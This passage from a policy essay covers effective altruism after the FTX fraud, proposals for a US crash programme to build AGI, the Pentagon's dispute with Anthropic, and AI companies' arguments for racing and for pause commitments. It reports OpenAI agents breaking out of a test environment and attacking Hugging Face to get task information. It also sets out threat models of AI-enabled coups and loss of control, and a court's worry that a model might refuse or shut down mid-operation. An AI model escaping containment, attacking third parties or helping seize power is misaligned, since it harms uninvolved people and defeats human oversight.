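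This is a plausible explanation of how the fraud began, but less so of how it continued, because testimony implies that Bankman-Fried had noticed something was wrong. Witnesses testified that he had FTX's revenue figures backdated and falsified, and that he asked the company's lawyer to come up with legal justifications for the missing money. He wasn't surprised when the lawyer told him that the facts didn't support them.

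MacAskill also argues that a utilitarian calculation can't have caused the fraud, because it was obviously a terrible bet from a utilitarian point of view. This argument is weaker, because we should expect terrible bets from a naive consequentialist, who leaves out the indirect harm.

MacAskill does worry that the philosophy had indirect effects. Bankman-Fried may have felt that his donations entitled him to behave badly elsewhere, which psychologists call "moral licensing", though MacAskill isn't sure how well the experiments on it replicate. Or he may have picked up a general habit of not worrying about downsides. Something like this probably happened. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong in itself has a strong reason not to take customers' deposits when lenders demand their money back, but if Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried had argued himself out of that view years earlier.

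### Whether the philosophy is to blame

Daily Nous found MacAskill's statement odd, because effective altruism grew out of Peter Singer's utilitarianism, and utilitarians are the people best known for thinking that ends justify means. The article concedes that utilitarians since Bentham have tried to show that their theory mostly agrees with common-sense morality, and that someone who accepts moral constraints can also be an effective altruist. But it doubts that MacAskill really believes the claim in his own book that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the best outcome. It describes effective altruism in practice as "something utilitarian-like" and says we shouldn't be surprised if its followers sometimes act accordingly.

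MacAskill's claim that the fraudsters had "abandoned" the movement's principles is also a problem because, if an effective altruist who commits fraud no longer counts as following effective altruism, no fraud can ever be evidence against it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism*, posted on the blog Crooked Timber, complains that utilitarians always respond this way to disasters they have been involved in, such as coercive eugenics. He says they blame misguided individuals or false beliefs and never ask whether utilitarian thinking itself goes wrong in practice. MacAskill had tweeted that he used to regard worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas as "speculative and unlikely". Schliesser found this astonishing because he thought such harms had already occurred.

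He is careful not to say that utilitarianism caused the fraud, and he describes himself as a fan of effective altruism, though not of longtermism. He wants utilitarians to investigate when their theory makes people dangerous to innocent others, as they would investigate a drug's side effects. It's hard to see how a utilitarian could object, since harm done by a theory's believers is one of the consequences of teaching it.

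Daily Nous replies that other moral theories have done no better when the public applies them. Crusaders killed people because they thought God had told them to, and we don't usually treat that as a refutation of religious ethics. This is a fair defence of utilitarianism as a theory, but it does little to defend a movement that recruits students, because the movement can choose what to teach them, and the article says that people usually pick up a crude version of the theory.

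One case also can't show whether utilitarians commit more fraud than other people. Many fraudsters know nothing about utilitarianism, and nearly all effective altruists are honest.

Other critics object to more than the movement's attitude to rules. *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays edited by Alice Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, argues that effective altruists favour results they can measure and so neglect activists who are trying to change unjust institutions. Schliesser similarly says that utilitarians find it more efficient to make money in crypto than to tackle structural injustice through politics. If these critics are right, Bankman-Fried's donations would have been a problem even if he had earned the money honestly.

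### Why nobody stopped him

Years earlier, in 2017, a group at Alameda told Bankman-Fried that the company would collapse under his leadership and that they would leave unless he did. They said he was reckless, wanted to double down when he should have accepted a lower return, and had no interest in management. He stayed, so they left, and both of his companies went on to be worth billions.

MacAskill kept in touch with several of the people who had left. He says that by 2022 they generally thought either that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. Leading venture capital firms had invested in FTX, and everyone assumed that these firms had checked it properly.

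Success is poor evidence of good judgment in somebody who takes enormous risks. If a thousand people each bet their fortune on five rounds of Cowen's game, about 965 will be ruined and 35 will be 32 times richer. Those 35 will look like geniuses, and a charity looking for a billionaire donor will meet only people like them. MacAskill thinks that Bankman-Fried kept winning his gambles and that the success corrupted him.

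In September 2022 MacAskill heard that FTX was raising money in the Middle East and thought it odd. He asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no. Singh later pleaded guilty. MacAskill did at least ask, but Singh, the only person he is known to have asked, was an insider with a great deal to lose.

Better governance would certainly have helped inside FTX. Bankman-Fried told the jury that his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk management team. This plays down the loss of $8 billion, but a chief risk officer with real power might have stopped him. It's less clear what the charities could have done. They had no right to inspect FTX's accounts, and professional investors with far more money at stake missed the fraud. They could have been slower to associate themselves with him publicly. MacAskill did see some danger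 in the association. Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, but MacAskill thought it was a bad idea to tie a foundation to a crypto company and pushed for a separate brand, which led to the Future Fund.

### What effective altruists did next

Effective Ventures, a charity MacAskill helped found, hired a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. During the investigation, the charity firmly discouraged those closely involved from speaking publicly, so MacAskill did not give his account until seventeen months after the collapse. This was normal legal caution, but it meant that one of the movement's best-known thinkers was largely silent while others were deciding what to learn from the fraud.

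The movement also got some new leaders. Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* announced a new head for the Centre for Effective Altruism, after a search that considered hundreds of candidates and used dozens of blinded work tests. The search was careful, but it didn't give anyone the power to question a billionaire.

By the time he spoke to Clearer Thinking, MacAskill had moved on to how to govern a world with AGI. He worried that a single person might control an automated army and police force, which would make coups easier and dictatorships more stable. He didn't present this worry as a lesson from FTX, but FTX is a good reason to take it seriously, because sensible people trusted Bankman-Fried, a clever young man with a noble aim, and few of them could check what he was doing.

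The lesson about following rules has survived in discussions of AI. Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, whom many effective altruists read, were still arguing in 2026 that people shouldn't commit obvious crimes to prevent a catastrophe. The lesson about gambling is harder to apply, because a person can bet with other people's lives without breaking any rule against fraud. Suppose the head of an AI company says openly that his next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases. He hasn't lied or stolen anything, but almost none of the people whose lives he would risk have agreed to the bet, just as FTX's customers never agreed to let Bankman-Fried gamble with their savings.

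## The national-security case for a crash programme to build AGI

Some people think the state should take charge of building AGI, and do it as fast as possible, because otherwise a hostile country will build it first. They also argue that an elected government can at least claim to act for its citizens, while the head of an AI company who risks everyone's lives has asked almost none of them. They want a crash programme, meaning a government-led, highly funded and usually secret effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

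### Why Aschenbrenner expects the state to take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. He expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whoever is president.

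Aschenbrenner bases his forecast partly on Covid. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of a year's national income. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will follow the same pattern. He expects models to keep improving until most scientists and officials agree that AGI is close. Then he expects something to frighten Washington, perhaps an AI that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies.

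He doesn't think the government has to nationalise the AI companies. It might deal with them as it deals with Boeing, or they might "voluntarily" agree to merge. Either way, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707.

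Some of this looks right so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that in September the leading developers signed an accord at the White House, under which each will let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories. But the developers haven't merged, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to police themselves. The companies therefore remain in charge, which Aschenbrenner thought the government would not tolerate.

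### Why a lead might buy safety

Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superintelligence as well as about China, and thinks a crash programme would help with both. He imagines an official deciding whether to start the next training run. Waiting three months would clarify the ambiguous safety measurements, but spies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead.

A country that is a year ahead in developing AGI can wait three months and still be nine months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall a month behind. Aschenbrenner calls this kind of delay "spending" some of the lead. He thinks competing companies can't do it because each fears that another American company will overtake it, whereas a merged project would have no domestic rivals. He also thinks that no private company can stop Chinese spies from copying its models, and that a company's precautions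 are useless if whoever steals the models doesn't follow them.

This is a good argument for wanting a lead, but the lead only helps if somebody is willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A president who believes this will find it very hard to give up three of those months because of ambiguous measurements.

A crash programme may also fail to increase America's lead. Suppose America is twelve months ahead of China and a crash programme speeds it up by six months, but China responds with its own programme and speeds up by nine. America's lead then shrinks to nine months, and both countries reach superintelligence sooner, with less time for safety research.

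The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent for a crash programme. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that America had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. That is a much longer lead than anyone now expects in AI. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear escalation at between one in three and even. By the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had the bomb. Aschenbrenner names that treaty as a model for what America should do with its lead in AI, but America's lead in atomic weapons didn't produce the treaty.

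Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle these decisions competently, but he claims start-ups would do worse. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because the crucial year will feel more like fighting a war than setting safety standards.

### Who would control it

A company that owned superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner therefore considers it more radical to leave AI to private executives than to put it under state control. He says the US military could already seize power, but centuries-old laws, courts and customs prevent it, including the custom that generals refuse illegal orders.

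Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, agrees about the executives. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch nuclear weapons, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors. But Gibbons uses this comparison to argue for a slower timetable, with guardrails on all the companies and possibly delays in releasing their models, so that the government has time to deal with the dangers.

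AI Frontiers argues that Aschenbrenner's fear also counts against his own proposal. If superintelligence is stronger than every foreign army, it would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and the police, so whoever controlled it inside the government could ignore them.

Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that America has managed this with nuclear weapons. But he says in a footnote that a chief executive who attempted a coup wouldn't need his employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. A president with the same AI wouldn't need the generals either, so their right to refuse an illegal order would no longer protect the country.

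He does suggest some protections. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, and he doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress as a whole and even the vice-president didn't know about. He would also bring in allies such as Britain and Japan, partly as a check on how America uses its power. These protections would help most at the beginning, while the project's leaders still needed others' cooperation.

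### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

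The Commission asked for the executive branch to have the authority and money to sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for the secretary of defence to give a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, to the things AI depends on. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before their other orders, so an AI project would get a transformer before a hospital that needed the same one.

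These are large powers, but the companies would still do the work. The Commission didn't ask for a secret site or for a general to run the laboratories, and it didn't say what evidence would show that the race was over. It can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme.

In its April 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project*, the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, partly because they rely on parts made in China. If that is right, a government that raced first and dealt with security later could end up paying for China's AGI as well as its own. Hurrying would also leave less time to build the security that such a programme especially needs.

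### What Washington has actually started

Officials have been much readier to compare AI efforts to the Manhattan Project than to adopt its methods. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". On 24 November that year President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

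The Genesis Mission mostly pays for scientific research that uses AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort to unite 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, as Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The projects include work on nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The mission's official aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

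Genesis also has a much smaller budget than the Manhattan Project had. Huxiu puts the federal commitment at a little over $5 billion. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of national income a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. At that rate, the federal money promised to Genesis would last about three weeks. Adjusted only for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in total, still about six times the Genesis commitment.

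Genesis could grow into a government effort to build AGI. AI developers have promised it $2.4 billion worth of computing power, and the national laboratories would be a useful place for such an effort to start. Townhall instead asks Trump to direct the mission at curing cancer, and wants the companies to commit three-quarters of their computing power to serving users rather than building AI that improves itself.

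On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. So when the White House now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win, it may mean only that it wants American companies to lead in AI.

The same is true of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force of senior officials with 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how the government responds to AI hacks and breaches under its existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it won't be a research laboratory. Unlike the Manhattan Project under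 General Groves, it is supposed to consult groups including consumers and religious organisations.

| | What it would produce | Who does the work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb | Scientists and contractors, in secret, under the army | Succeeded in 1945 |
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Superintelligence | Merged AI companies on secure sites | A prediction |
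| The Commission's programme | AGI | Companies with long government contracts | A recommendation |
| Genesis Mission | Scientific discoveries | Universities, national laboratories and companies | Under way |
| Super Intelligence Force | A report | Senior officials | Due in early February |

In November the Justice Department added its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will pursue foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI. None of these bodies is building AGI.

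The argument for a crash programme has reached the people who could start one. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier for America to deal with AI's other risks. This is an official version of Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead. Clayton's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, will recommend what role the government should play.

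### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even without a crash programme, the government has acted against an AI company that refused its terms. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the order of events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

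*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes Hegseth as acting on urgent national-security grounds. Yet in September the Pentagon was still moving its classified AI work off Claude and expected to finish by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Replacing software in secret systems takes time, so the delay doesn't prove that the risk was imaginary. But the department evidently thought it safer to keep using Claude for six months than to switch it off.

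Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked a government-wide ban on its products. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Gibbons, who published four days later, writes that the courts found the department's action unlawful, but this is now true of only one of the designations.

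Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference between the two laws. The law in the San Francisco case applies only to a supplier with bad motives, and nobody showed that Anthropic had any. The appeals court read the other law as requiring only that the secretary's fear be reasonable. The judges pointed to an agency where Claude wouldn't help researchers with their questions, and to Anthropic's claim that one possible military operation would violate the company's terms. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a bad motive.

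The majority imagined an AI model shutting down in the middle of a military operation. That worry is reasonable, and it supports Aschenbrenner's view that a private company shouldn't be able to veto an elected government's military actions. But a department that distrusts a supplier can buy from another one. Hegseth had also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, until Lin blocked his order.

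Anthropic's conditions may not have been the problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The two companies' contracts may differ in who decides whether a use is forbidden. The appeals court did stress that Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude, so the model can refuse.

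On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

The dispute should trouble people who rely on the courts to control a crash programme. According to Steptoe, the appeals court held that judges should resolve ambiguities in this law in the government's favour because it involves national security. If other courts do the same, officials will face weaker scrutiny when they call a matter urgent and vital to the nation. The case has also lasted nine months so far, while Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week during the crucial stage of AI development.

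### Why a rival might not let anyone win

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different objection to the plan. They argue that a crash programme assumes China would do nothing to stop it. None of them is hostile to American power. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, when the paper came out.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would have a reason to stop an American crash programme to build superintelligence before it finished. If the programme succeeded, China would be permanently at America's mercy, and if America lost control of its AI, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China could start by having spies or hackers quietly spoil a training run, and go on to attack power stations or data centres.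 The three think that each country will hold back from a bid for superintelligence because it knows the other would sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also say America should keep AI chips away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

The threat of an attack deters a rival only if the attack would set the rival back by more than a few months. It may also be hard to tell which data centre to attack. AI Frontiers says a superintelligence project would stand out because of its computing power, its electricity use and the movements of famous researchers. A new site in the desert would stand out in this way, but companies now develop their most advanced models within the same industry that serves ordinary customers. Townhall cites an estimate that these companies use less than 40% of their computing power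 to serve customers. If the rest counts as a bid for superintelligence, China would have to attack most of the American AI industry.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more worried about the technology itself. In November 2026 he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, and that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

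AI Frontiers sets out three dangers that a country racing to build AGI would have to survive. The country must avoid provoking an attack, then keep control of an AI it built in a hurry, and finally stop that AI's owners from taking over. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each danger, its chance of surviving all three would be about one in three.

The article also disputes the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It thinks America and China are in a "trust dilemma", where both would prefer that nobody raced and each races only because it expects the other to. We can see the difference by giving America's possible outcomes some invented scores:

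| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **America races** | 8 | 2 |

If America is certain that China will hold back, it should hold back too, because 10 is better than 8. If it is certain that China will race, it should race. When it isn't sure, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do so is greater than

*b* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is how much better it is for both to hold back than for America to race alone, and *b* is how much better it is to race against a racing China than to be left behind. Here both are 2, so America should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

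Most of the disagreement about a crash programme is about *a* and *b*. Aschenbrenner thinks that being left behind would be a catastrophe. If we lower the payoff for being left behind from 0 to −10, *b* becomes 12, and America should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that China will too. If winning alone is better than mutual restraint, *a* is negative and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so America should race whatever China does. But someone who thinks that whoever wins will lose control of the AI will put *b* close to zero, because it makes little difference whose AI destroys the world. She should want America to hold back even if she hardly trusts China to do the same.

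Inspections help by making each side more confident in the other. AI Frontiers suggests monitoring electricity use, auditing data centres and building monitoring into the chips, and it argues that inspections needn't be perfect if both countries really want to avoid a race. This seems right if *b* is small, but if it is large, a country would need very good inspections before it could safely stop. So far neither government has agreed to any inspections. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, has warned American negotiators to think about what information they can expect in return for what they share.

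### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Chessen and Martell, who formerly worked on AI at the State Department and the Pentagon, also want a huge national programme, but they would model it on the Apollo moon landings rather than the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military and had a single product. Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced new industries and a generation of engineers. Martell's mother took a mathematics degree in 1962 on an Apollo scholarship.

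They think AGI will be more like electricity than like a bomb, so they expect the country that uses it most widely to benefit most. Their programme would pay for things such as AI education, advice for small businesses, safety research and power stations. They also doubt that America would win a simple contest to build the most, since China plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

Secrecy would make this harder because people don't trust what they can't see. Chessen and Martell point out that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people turned against it because they associated it with nuclear weapons. They fear that a secret military AGI would turn people against AI in the same way.

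If they are right that AGI isn't a "wonder weapon", most of the case for a crash programme fails, because coming second by six months would matter no more than it did with electricity. If they are wrong, their openness could give the weapon to everyone. Apollo was also under pressure from a race with the Soviet Union. Kennedy had promised a moon landing before 1970, and in January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire while testing a spacecraft that NASA had built in a hurry.

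Gibbons faults the nuclear comparison for a different reason, concluding that "surety" will be much harder to achieve with AI than with bombs. The US military uses that term for how it keeps its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible, and the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI couldn't keep its agents inside a test environment even when it meant to.

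Part of this supports Aschenbrenner, since governments are better than start-ups at guarding dangerous things. But guards at a data centre are there mainly to stop intruders, and Gibbons also worries that something inside could escape.

### The bomb that outlived its reason

The physicist Leo Szilard had good reasons to hurry in 1939. Two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December. Germany had many of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Hungary, wrote a letter warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, and Albert Einstein signed and sent it that August.

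Officials took more than two years to act on it. Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and how the American uranium committee ignored a British report that a bomb could be built. The full effort began only in December 1941. Szilard thought that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. People who believe that governments are paying too little attention to AI can fairly cite this delay.

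In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He concluded that Germany wasn't close to building an atomic bomb. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt it on an industrial scale. When Goudsmit told an army officer how wonderful it was that America wouldn't have to use its own bomb, the officer replied that if America had such a weapon, it would use it.

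Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Russians, who were then America's allies. Late that year, the head of the British team told Rotblat that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas.

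Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. According to him, the most common reason for staying was curiosity, since people had worked on the theory for years and wanted to see if it was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to argue about its future afterwards. A few agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their careers. He thought most weren't troubled and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

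Rotblat's colleagues also didn't hear his argument, because he had to promise not to discuss it with them and to let them think he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany surrendered. The idea had hardly come up at the time. Szilard stayed too, but in July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. About 70 scientists signed it, but it didn't reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

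Someone who feared only a German bomb could reasonably have kept working for a while after November 1944, because the intelligence might have been wrong, but should have stopped when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The first atomic test took place ten weeks later.

A crash programme to build AGI would be at least as hard to stop. Its scientists would be just as curious, and the AI companies that joined it would have their own reasons to continue. Its staff would also depend on secret intelligence to know whether a rival was close. Americans misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when many believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

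The Commission named no condition for ending its programme. Aschenbrenner expects normal commerce to resume once the world has "stabilized", but he doesn't say who would decide that it had. Congress could set up a small group outside the project, give it all the intelligence on China, and require it to report every few months on whether the original reason for the project still held. Funding could then expire unless Congress voted to renew it. These rules would be easiest to pass early, before the project had spent its first hundred billion dollars.

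## The AI companies' case for building what they fear

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI agree with Aschenbrenner that careful people should reach powerful AI first, but they think a company can be careful enough. They also acknowledge the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), a critical essay by a Swedish mathematician, cites both remarks.

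Most people who thought their product had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would refuse to make it. The companies' reason for making it anyway has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. One more company in the race adds little to the danger.
3. A careful company at the front can make the whole industry safer.
4. That company will hold back when it counts.

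This is an emergency argument in which the extraordinary act is to build the dangerous thing.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stated the first premise in 2023, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. They argued that even a global surveillance regime might fail, because the benefits are tremendous, the cost falls every year and more and more people are trying. In January 2026, Amodei called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

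"Inevitable" could mean that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, or that it will arrive in the next few years whatever anyone does. The first is quite likely. But the case for joining the race depends on something closer to the second, because a company that speeds up AI by five years takes five years away from safety research. The companies no longer seem to believe the second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing down might gain a year or two, which could greatly reduce the risk.

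The companies have also helped make the race inevitable. As Häggström recounts, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and later the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each later group added a competitor because it thought the existing ones weren't safe enough, but at most one of the four companies can be the most careful.

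Amodei's other reason for thinking he can't stop is China. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes it can be safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei does, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a fair request, because two of Amodei's three reasons have nothing to do with China, and he can't use his rivals to justify building AI if he would keep building it after they had all stopped.

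### What a careful company changes

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies have to copy them. He says this is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit tells him she chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He says they almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

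Some evidence suggests that this works. Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities in September 2023. OpenAI had a similar one by December, and Google DeepMind by the following May. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI soon promised the same. However, thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

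Amodei admits a tension in his strategy. A leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent when a company isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have had some of the same influence while accelerating its rivals less.

One of the clearest defences of staying in the race is RogerDearnaley's comment on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Then stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic.

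But Anthropic may not get there first even if it stays. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If the extra competition also makes everybody hurry, and this takes seven points off every company's chances, the world would be slightly safer without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals ten points safer as well, the world is better off with it again, by about six points. In general, a careful company reduces the danger only if

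*wg* + (1 − *w*)*i* > *h*,

where *w* is its chance of winning, *g* is how much safer its AI would be than a rival's, *i* is how much its example improves its rivals, and *h* is the harm done by the extra speed.

Nobody has measured any of these. The founders of a careful company will tend to overestimate *g* and *i*, since high values reflect well on them, and *h* is easy to overlook because the harm happens at other companies.

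### Anthropic's promise to pause

The fourth premise, that the careful company will hold back when it matters, is easier to check because Anthropic put it in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set safety standards that became stricter as models became more capable. Under the policy, the company would pause training more powerful models if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to meet those standards.

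Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might relax its limits in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. The example given was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. This exception is close to Walzer's supreme emergency. A 2024 revision went further. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating a serious risk without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

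Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies mainly on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models.

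Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Critics thought Anthropic had just given up its promise under competitive pressure. The AI policy publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The critics are mostly right. A company gives up little by pausing when no competitor is close behind, so the promise to pause mattered mainly for when one was. Version 3.0 now excludes that situation, which leaves a much weaker promise. The policy was also the kind of rule that Hare wanted people to choose while calm, and Anthropic rewrote it as the pressure increased.

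Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. A lone pause could make things worse if *g* and *i* are large, and withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But both points were equally true in 2023, when the company presented its willingness to pause as a reason to trust it.

In the November essay, Amodei says that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. The promise depends on Amodei reaching a conclusion he has strong reasons to avoid.

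### The pauses and delays of 2026

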